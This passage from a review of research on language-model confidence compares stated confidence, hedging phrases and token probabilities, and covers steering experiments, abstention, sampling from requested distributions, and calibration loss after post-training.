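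The researchers then tried a stronger kind of prompt, also called MetaFaith. It tells the model that it is very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. Other language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 20 versions of this prompt. Averaged over the datasets, it raised cMFG by as much as 0.30 over no instruction and 0.24 over a simple one, with little effect on accuracy. The researchers also tested the hedging examples without the description of the model's abilities. On PopQA the scores were:

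| Model | Simple instruction | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging examples alone account for between half and nearly four fifths of the gain. *MetaFaith* takes the remaining improvement as evidence that it helps to describe the model as aware of its uncertainty. That may be right, but none of these scores exceeds the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging everything equally. The cMFG score alone doesn't show whether a rise came from hedges in the right places or from more hedges everywhere.

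*MetaFaith* also tested whether methods for improving calibration make wording more faithful. A prompt that has the model list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence lowered cMFG to between 0.17 and 0.29 on four models. Adjusting the temperature to improve calibration had mixed effects. The very low scores raise the same problem of interpretation, but the results give no reason to expect that better calibration will make a model's wording match its confidence more closely.

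### Whether hedging phrases have a stable meaning

Decisiveness measures how people understand a phrase. A model might use "perhaps" differently, for example whenever its confidence is about 0.9. Its wording would then seem unfaithful to most readers, but someone who knew how the model used such words could still infer its confidence from them. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this possibility on 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

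They averaged the model's confidence, again estimated from repeated samples, over all the sentences containing each phrase. If "I think" occurs in three sentences with confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, its value is 0.8. They treated the absence of a hedge as one more phrase. If a model had its own reliable vocabulary for confidence, the values would differ between phrases but stay the same across tasks.

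Each phrase's value was fairly stable within a task. Its value on one set of questions predicted the confidence of new sentences from the same task with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. The error was 0.12 to 0.29 when the new sentences came from a different task. For several models, the values were also higher on tasks where the model was more accurate, so a reader would have to know the task to interpret a phrase.

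Different phrases also had similar values. Liu and Cohan measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0 if all phrases have the same value. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and was lowest for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer and more capable models did not distinguish more sharply between phrases. On most tasks confidence ran from 0 to 1, so a narrow range of confidence does not explain the similarity on those tasks.

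The ranking of phrases looked more consistent. If "probably" went with higher confidence than "possibly" on one task, it tended to do so on others, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for most models. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It didn't fall for every model, and for Qwen3-1.7B it stayed the same. For most models, then, readers can infer much less about confidence from which hedge the model uses than from whether it hedges at all.

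Liu and Cohan also repeated the test on four models with a MetaFaith-style prompt. The coefficient of variation fell in all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the phrases became even less distinct. This is further evidence that part of the gain in cMFG comes from more hedging in general, but it isn't proof, because a model could also become more faithful by choosing better when to hedge at all.

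### Models that reason before answering

Yoon and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that models that write out their reasoning first are better at stating how sure they are. Yona, Geva and Matias cite this result and similar work by Podolak and Verma as a sign that models can use information about their own confidence. They add that reasoning models also make more factual errors, so a model can express its confidence better without knowing more.

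These studies don't settle whether reasoning makes stated confidence more consistent with token confidence. Kim and Kang left Yoon and colleagues' study out of their review because it had not evaluated a token score. In their own main test, they switched off thinking mode for Qwen3.5-9B, the only model that had one. Liu and Cohan included models that can reason before answering, such as GPT-5, but did not compare results with and without reasoning.

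Anyone making such a comparison would also have to choose the context in which to measure the token score. If the model's credence is 0.70 given only the question and 0.99 after one piece of reasoning, as in the earlier example, a stated confidence of 0.7 matches the first but not the second. The 0.7 figure is more useful to a user who wants to know whether the model would give the same answer again.

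## How stated confidence is computed and how it can be changed

When a model writes "80%" after an answer, it could be computing that number from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, if its internal vectors still encode them. A correlation between stated confidence and token probability doesn't prove this, because both may be high on easy questions for unrelated reasons. To test it, researchers have altered models' internal vectors and observed how the stated confidence changes.

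### Where the number comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They had the model answer trivia questions, then gave it a new prompt containing, in order, the question, its answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and "Confidence:". The model replied with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

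Attention carries information only forward through a text, so the vector at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating. If the model works out its confidence only when asked, there should be no confidence signal at the line break to alter.

To look for a confidence signal, the researchers used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the network's own vectors while it runs. Their steering vector was the average vector from 25 questions with the highest confidence ratings minus the average from 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so this vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break after the answer raised the ratings on new questions, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 for the line break, and at layers 30 to 35 for the final colon, where the model produces the rating.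 Steering the token just after the line break had no effect. A confidence signal thus seems to form right after the answer and reach the colon several layers later.

The line break might instead hold the content of the answer, which the model evaluates later. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by replacing the line break's vector with the one from another question. If the model rates "Canberra" as almost certain, inserting the vector from a question it rated "No chance" lowers that rating, although the question and answer in the prompt are unchanged. Vectors from questions with similar ratings had a smaller effect, so the line break carries information about confidence.

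Ablation tests whether the ratings depend on this signal. The researchers replaced the vector at the line break with an average over 100 questions, half with high ratings and half with low ones, which removes anything specific to the current question. This only partly disrupted the ratings, with the largest effect at layer 25. In a second test, they blanked out the answer, which lowered the ratings to the bottom class, and then restored only the original vector at the line break. At layer 25 this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's vector recovered none. The line break is therefore one of several sources of the rating. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, ablating the line break had no more effect than ablating the neighbouring token, although restoring it still recovered confidence. The reasoning text also contained information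 about confidence, which probably made up for the loss.

Kumaran and colleagues traced how information reaches the confidence rating by blocking attention between chosen positions. With a short prompt for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. With the original long prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect, probably because information can also pass through the hundred or so tokens between them.

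Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model computes confidence automatically as it answers. In these tests, however, the answer was already in the prompt. A transformer computes the same vectors for a text whether it writes or reads it, but the prompt that produced the answers began with the confidence instructions, so the two texts differed. The experiments show more directly that a confidence signal forms without a request for it once the model has processed a finished answer.

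### Whether the signal is token confidence

If the rating were a readout of token confidence, the answer's token probabilities should predict it well. Kumaran and colleagues summarised them in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities, and the values for the first and last tokens. They measured prediction with R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a regression can explain. The unique contribution of the vector at the line break is

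unique R² = R² (vector and summaries) − R² (summaries alone).

The six summaries of token probabilities together explained 0.10 of the variation in the confidence ratings. Adding the vector from layer 40, where its contribution was largest, raised this to 0.48. Measuring the token probabilities under a different prompt does not seem to have caused the low figure of 0.10. Even in the run that produced the answers, the mean log-probability explained only 0.049 of the variation in that run's ratings.

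The final vector at the colon just before the answer produces the probabilities for the first answer token, but steering, restoring or ablating vectors at that colon did not affect the confidence rating. So when this model writes "80%", the number mostly does not come from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer.

Some of the information behind the 0.38 may play no part in the rating, because the regression used the line break at layer 40, while the final colon draws on the line break mainly at layers 30 to 36. The size also depends on the regression. In another analysis with a different penalty on large coefficients, the line break's vector alone explained about 0.75. All six summaries describe only the wording the model wrote. Kumaran and colleagues did not test sampling agreement, which also counts other wordings, so the rating could still partly reflect the model's distribution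 over answers.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model may hold information about its accuracy without using it when it states its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for internal signals of both accuracy and stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and recorded the share that was correct. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector, to predict this share before the model had written anything. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

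In the version of Qwen2.5-7B without post-training, the accuracy probe reached an R² of 0.55 on new questions, and the stated-confidence probe reached 0.85. The cosine between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 would mean that the vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but does not use it when doing so.

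Two directions at right angles do not by themselves establish this. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and that the accuracy probe reads x and the confidence probe reads y. The probes are at right angles, but if x equals y on every question, their readings agree perfectly. In general, for weight vectors a and c,

covariance of the two readings = aᵀΣc,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The readings can be strongly correlated whatever the angle. Small cosines are also common by chance in spaces with thousands of dimensions. What a right angle does imply is that moving an activation along c leaves the reading along a unchanged, so it should be possible to alter the stated confidence without altering the accuracy estimate.

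Miao and Ungar's further tests are better evidence that the signals are separate. After they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the stated-confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its R². The highest correlation between any combinations of the two sets of directions was 0.40, and it was lower in most layers. The two signals are therefore weakly related in this model. But Miao and Ungar trained neither probe on token probabilities, so a gap between stated confidence and accuracy is a calibration failure and not necessarily an inconsistency with token probabilities.

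The relation also changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activation for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the two differences rose to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. But in the joint task the model had to give the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had solved anything. The instruction to solve the problem must have caused the change, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself interferes.

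### Steering the statement towards accuracy

To obtain a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked each question with 11 notes that encouraged low or high confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for confidence ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions. Comparing ratings of the same question keeps its difficulty out of the vector. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Mistral 7B's average stated confidence was 64.7%. Adding the vector at a strength of −0.75 lowered it to 23.1%, and a strength of +0.75 raised it to 99.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence changed much less on some tasks, rising from 52.6% to 64.1% on TruthfulQA over the same range. Vectors from models without post-training also worked on their post-trained versions.

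The researchers chose a separate steering strength for each question, because a single strength would move all ratings in the same direction. They used the accuracy probe to set a target, say 40%, and a curve fitted on other questions to find the strength that produces an average rating of 40%. They applied the steering in a separate run that produced only the rating, so the solutions did not change. The table gives the ECE on MATH in percentage points. SteerConf, an earlier method, combines the ratings from cautious and confident prompts.

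| Model | Token confidence | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Stated confidence, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

Steering reduced the error by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. The steered figures are averages over 50 ratings per question, so a single rating could be further off. The probe already provides the estimate, and steering only gets the model to write it.

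This method aligns stated confidence with correctness, which can leave it far from token confidence. In Llama, steering made stated confidence much better calibrated, but it remained inconsistent with token confidence. The average distance from accuracy was 10.5 points for steered stated confidence and 68.5 for token confidence. If both figures refer to the same questions, stated and token confidence must differ by at least 68.5 − 10.5 = 58 points on average.

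### Which score predicts what the model does next

Confidence scores can also predict behaviour, such as whether a model will withhold an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, then saw the same questions with a fifth option that let it abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of them. For every 0.1 increase in its token confidence from the first round, the probability of abstaining fell by about 12 percentage points. The effect of token confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, but token confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (pseudo-R² of 0.106). In all four models analysed, adding stated confidence improved the prediction, although stated confidence separated right from wrong answers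 less well than token confidence did.

The same team steered Gemma 3 27B and moved its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. They present this as evidence that confidence causes the model's decision to answer or abstain. But they built the steering vector by contrasting questions with high and low values of the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. Adding such a vector would likely shift probability away from the abstain option, whether or not the vector represents confidence in the answer.

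Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the decision from the answer. A model answered a question and rated its answer. Later, a new prompt presented the answer again, and the model decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well each confidence score predicted this decision and how well it predicted correctness:

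gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

The AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness, over 46 combinations of model, task, prompt and rating format. For token confidence, the average gap was close to zero. In the four models that did not reason first, token confidence predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. In the four reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence was just as large, but token confidence is harder to interpret because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it.

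Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness even if it were only an estimate of correctness. For example, if the model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He interprets the remainder as a separate readiness to commit to the answer.

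Error in a single estimate could produce the same pattern, without any separate signal for commitment. If the model overestimates its chance of being right on some question by 0.2, the error raises the rating and makes the model more willing to give the answer, but doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct. The remainder would then predict decisions but not correctness. The results still show that ratings and decisions share something that token confidence lacks.

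Activations in Gemma 4 31B support this. A probe on the vector just after the answer, before the model had received the prompt about withholding, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Kumaran also compared the direction that separates high from low stated confidence with the one that separates high from low token confidence. Their cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in one layer of Gemma 3 27B. This comparison measures consistency more directly than Miao and Ungar's, and it suggests that the two kinds of confidence overlap inside the network. After Kumaran removed the overlap in Gemma 4, steering along either direction still changed how often the model withheld its answer.

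The two abstention studies are compatible, since token confidence predicts abstention in both, but their designs favour different scores. In the GPT-4o study, abstaining was a fifth option next to the answers, so the decision came from much the same next-token distribution as token confidence. In Kumaran's study, the stated confidence rating and the decision whether to abstain were both judgments of a finished answer in a new prompt. This similarity may partly explain why stated confidence predicted abstention better than token confidence did in that study.

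Neither stated nor token confidence predicted behaviour well when the action was further removed from the question. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events, then had them bet on the same events at a prediction market's odds. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 should bet against it if the market price implies 0.7. By either measure of confidence, the models bet in the direction their own beliefs implied at most 79% of the time, and some GPT models bet the wrong way in most cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin, so they did not simply misunderstand betting.

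The market odds appeared only in the betting prompt, so a model may have revised its belief on seeing them. If it did, the earlier probability was the wrong one to compare with the bet. However, the prompt told models to follow their own beliefs, and when the researchers changed the goal of the betting, the bets still went in the same direction about 85 to 90% of the time. The bets therefore followed a stable pattern, but the elicited beliefs did not predict it.

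In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and scored whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. A score of 1 means they always did, and −1 means they always defended the doubtful ones more often. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when its confidence was measured by sampling agreement and −0.89 when it was measured by token confidence. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 with token confidence. No single confidence measure was the best predictor for every model.

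### Training a model to state a different number

Steering needs access to a model's activations every time it is used, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights once. *ConfTuner* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score computed over confidence tokens. Let q(c) be the probability that the model writes confidence c, and let y be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

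loss = Σ q(c) × (c − y)², where the sum runs over all the permitted confidence values.

Suppose answers to a type of question are correct 70% of the time. A model that always writes "70%" has an average squared-error loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Always writing "100%" gives 0.30. Writing "100%" at random 70% of the time and "0%" the rest gives 0.42, although the average stated confidence is still 70%. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to the true rate of correct answers. Training needs only a label of right or wrong for each answer, with no target confidence.

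ConfTuner trains a model's stated confidence to match correctness, because y is the correctness label. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as Australia's capital, the loss pushes its stated confidence towards 0% because the answer is wrong. Replacing y with the model's sampling agreement in the same formula would train consistency instead, and the target would be close to 95%.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set a target confidence for each question based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to write its most frequent answer followed by this number.

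Cacioli had registered the plan and its success criteria in advance. The plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most frequent answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers. This removed nearly all the low targets, and the model learned to state high confidence on almost every question. The attempt failed by the registered criteria. Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not registered and describes as exploratory. As a control, he repeated this training with the targets shuffled among the questions.

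| | Before training | Registered plan | All questions | All questions, shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 | 0.501 |
| Near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% | – |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% | – |

The control shows that the gain depended on the targets and not just on learning a format. After the successful run, stated confidence also separated right from wrong answers better than the entropy of the first token's distribution, which had an AUROC of 0.701 before training. But the model almost always wrote "5%" or "95%". Its answers were correct 22.3% of the time when it wrote "5%" and 77.1% of the time when it wrote "95%", giving an ECE of about 0.18. The result comes from one training run of one model.

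Despite the title, the targets are based on how many sampled answers are correct, not on self-consistency in the sense of agreement between samples. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its answers agree completely, but its target is 5%. Cacioli therefore trained the stated confidence to match correctness, as ConfTuner does. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample score and treats it as the ceiling for the trained statement. That comparison is nearly circular, because the score counts correct answers using the answer key. Agreement alone would probably have a lower AUROC, since it is also high when a model repeats a wrong answer.

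Targets based on agreement would raise a further problem. The drop in accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7% shows that the training, as with RankAlign, changed the model's answers as well as its judgments of them. A statement trained to match the model's answer distribution from before training might therefore not match its distribution afterwards. A researcher would have to sample the answers again after training to check.

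## Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A prompt can ask a model to answer at random with given probabilities. The correct distribution is then known exactly, so a researcher can compare it with both the model's description and how often the model gives each answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to output A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it put A at about 70% and B at about 30%.

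The total variation distance between the answers and the target is ½(|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3. Other targets gave similar results:

| Target | Answers in 200 calls |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time |
| 70%, 30% | first option every time |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | first option in 98% |
| 1 or 5 with equal probability, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | first option every time |
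| 1 to 5 with equal probability | one number in 94.3% |

The instruction did affect the model's answers. The model never gave the forbidden answers 2, 3 and 4, and when Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages for A and B, it answered B in all 200 calls. It seems to have used the percentages to pick the single best answer.

Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts on five targets. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, and the other two asked for a description. Some of the eight also told the model about its earlier failures, gave examples of correct sampling or asked it to reason in steps. The average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the eight single-answer prompts and 0.03 for the two description prompts.

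One of the eight prompts told the model to write a random number between 0 and 1, then choose A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model followed this rule in all 200 calls, but its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A.

One of the two describing prompts asked for the probabilities, and the other asked for a list of 20 draws. The model wrote the 20 entries in nearly the same order each time, which suggests it was producing a list with the right proportions rather than sampling each entry. Each entry in a list can depend on the entries before it, whereas a separate call has no record of earlier answers. When the list had only one entry, the distance for the 70/30 target went back up to 0.30.

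The model can describe the 70/30 split by just repeating two numbers from its prompt. A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys was harder because the prompt did not contain the distribution. When GPT-4o described how the public had answered, the average distance from the survey results was 0.22. When it instead answered as 100 simulated respondents, one per call, the average distance was 0.46.

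None of the ten prompts asked the model to forecast its own answers, so neither kind of description is a report of its own probabilities. In the first example, an accurate report would be "I will answer A every time". The experiments therefore show that the model fails to turn a distribution it can describe into matching token probabilities, but not whether it would misreport those token probabilities if asked.

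### Why a higher temperature does not repair the sampling

Temperature divides every logit before softmax, so the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is

P(A) / P(B) = exp((z(A) − z(B)) / T).

For a 70/30 split this ratio must be 0.7/0.3, which gives

T = (z(A) − z(B)) / ln(0.7/0.3).

The logarithm is about 0.85, so a gap of 14 between the logits requires a temperature of about 17. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 for this target. At temperature 1, that gap makes A about 2.5 million times as probable as B and, as expected, B never appeared in 200 calls. Even at temperature 2, the highest OpenAI's interface allows, A is about 1,600 times as probable as B.

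Removing the limit would not help much, because temperature also acts on the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose that 50,000 other tokens each have a logit 40 below A's. At a temperature of 17, each is about a tenth as probable as A, so together they are nearly 5,000 times as probable as A. The model would hardly ever write either letter. No finite temperature can reach the target that gives 1 and 5 equal probability, because that target requires a gap of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the measured gap was 9.21.

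The instruction itself made the problem worse. Without it, A's logit was 6.50 above B's, so asking for variety more than doubled the gap.

### The role of post-training

Jang and colleagues compared three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their base versions, which have had no post-training. After post-training, the average distance over five targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral v0.3 and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The base models were still far from perfect, and on the 70/30 target, Llama's base version did worse than the post-trained one, with a distance of 0.15 against 0.02.

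In OLMo-2, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, the distance grew at every stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what any stage would do by itself.

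The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the post-trained models had none, which might explain part of the difference. Another experiment avoided this by using one prompt throughout and changing only the weights:

weights = base weights + α × (post-trained weights − base weights).

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the post-trained model, and 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. The average distances were:

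| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, example answers only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full post-training | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Over the same range, the average probability of Qwen2.5's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. Not all further training has this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained from the same base on trillions more tokens that are not instructions, and its distance was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203 in that comparison.

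This is fairly strong evidence that post-training made sampling worse in these models, though the size of the effect may vary between models. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, while the newer GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%. On a 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77% of calls, close to the correct 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time on each task.

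### Training a model to sample

If the fault lies in the logits, further training might correct it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, to sample from distributions named in its prompt. Its errors did not always concentrate probability on a single answer. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

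They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of replies to one prompt and scores each of them. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then makes replies with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. But when the goal is to match a distribution, a single reply of "A" is neither right nor wrong, because only the whole group can match it. If every reply gets the group's score, subtracting the average leaves zero for all of them and the model learns nothing.

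Arabi and colleagues instead score each reply by how rare its answer is among the other replies:

score = 2 × (target probability of the answer − share of the other replies that give it).

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 11 replies contains ten As and one B. Nine of the other ten replies match each A, so each A scores 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. No other reply matches the B, so it scores 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. The average is about −0.31, and subtracting it leaves −0.09 for each A and 0.91 for the B. Training therefore makes B more probable. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before the average is subtracted, the expected update reduces the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. Subtracting the average adds only a small bias when the group is large.

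The model trained on 80 targets from five families of distributions, such as biased coins. The next table gives results for 100 targets from five other families. The error is the median total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
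| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Arabi and colleagues' score | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Training removed 36% of the error on these new families, and 67% on new targets from most of the families it had trained on. Supervised training did better on those new targets but badly damaged the model's other abilities. A second experiment used opinion questions and draws of coloured balls from an urn. The new score removed 80 to 92% of the error on test prompts of the same kinds, but MMLU fell by 2.1 points, a larger drop than chance would explain.

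The method may not work on a model as extreme as GPT-4o was in the first example. If all 64 replies in a group are A, each scores 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6, which is also the group average, so the scores provide no training signal. When the probability of B is less than one in a million, almost every group would contain only A. Training would first have to make B appear occasionally.

The results also only partly support the claim that models can describe distributions they can't sample from. For most families of distributions, the untrained model named the distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. But when it had to write out possible answers with their probabilities, the median distance from the target was 0.71, about as bad as its sampling. A model can name a binomial distribution from the prompt without being able to calculate its probabilities. The training rewards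 the model for matching the target in the prompt, so it makes the model consistent with its own description only when that description is correct.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training affects the probabilities of ordinary answers as well as those of random draws. The standard reference is OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023), which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

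Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this to free-text answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that matched the most common one, and tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated.

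Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration of base models by the pre-training loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 70% probability on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from that answer on all such questions would lower the loss, so training should already have made this change if it was easy to learn. Learning it requires the model to estimate, before it writes the first word, roughly how likely each answer is. A model that still has to reason its way to an answer can't easily do this, which would explain why reasoning spoils calibration. They prove some steps of this argument and support the rest with weaker theorems and experiments.

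Rewards for correct answers remove the pressure towards calibration. Suppose a calibrated model answers many questions, each with two possible answers to which it gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it samples, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always gives the more likely answer, it is right 70% of the time. A reward for correctness therefore pushes that answer's probability towards 1. At 1, accuracy is 12 points higher than with sampling, but the expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from 0 to 0.3. The same incentive would discourage random sampling, and Jang and colleagues suspect that rewards for single answers favour repetition.

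This can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2 had already become worse at sampling after training on example answers, before any reward was used. The reward may also be biased. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes work in which the models that score replies during training gave higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they were correct.

The loss of calibration can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o and 25.2% for a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on example answers and then on preferences. Adjusting the confidence scores with a base model as a guide reduced these errors to 7.0% and 5.4%, without requiring any correct answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that additional fine-tuning can also improve calibration,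 so the loss is at least partly reversible.

### A near-certain first word

Token probabilities can also become extreme where the choice of token hardly matters. A post-trained Gemma 4 model gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, but *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* reports that the model solved 96.66% of school mathematics problems when forced to start with that token and 96.63% when forced to start with the twentieth most likely one.

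Such tokens are usually openers like "First" or "Let", so the 0.995 reflects a habit of style. A bad opener's effect would also be hard to see when accuracy is this high. But Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar pattern at a lower accuracy, which fell only from 70.8% with its first choice of opener to 68.0% with its twentieth. In the base version of Gemma 4, accuracy did fall with less likely openers, and the first-token probabilities helped somewhat to predict which replies would succeed.

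Reinforcement learning could produce this habit because it gives every token in a successful reply the same credit. The usual opener appears in most successful replies, so it keeps gaining probability even if it did nothing to make them succeed. Qwen2.5-7B's most common opener became steadily more probable during such training. For Gemma 4, the comparison doesn't show which stage of post-training caused the habit.

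### What carries over to factual claims

A model that can't randomise on request is not necessarily overconfident about facts, and Jang and colleagues exclude factual recall from their claims. Giving A a probability of 1 is an error if the instruction asks for A 70% of the time, but a model asked for the capital of Australia may reasonably give "Canberra" a probability of 1, because the question has one correct answer and the model may know it. Overconfidence about facts is a calibration error, so the evidence for it comes from the calibration studies, not the sampling experiments.

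The advantage of describing a distribution over sampling from it doesn't extend to factual questions either. A factual question contains no target distribution for the model to repeat. The closest thing to a description is the model's stated confidence, which is often poorly calibrated, as in Kim and Kang's study.

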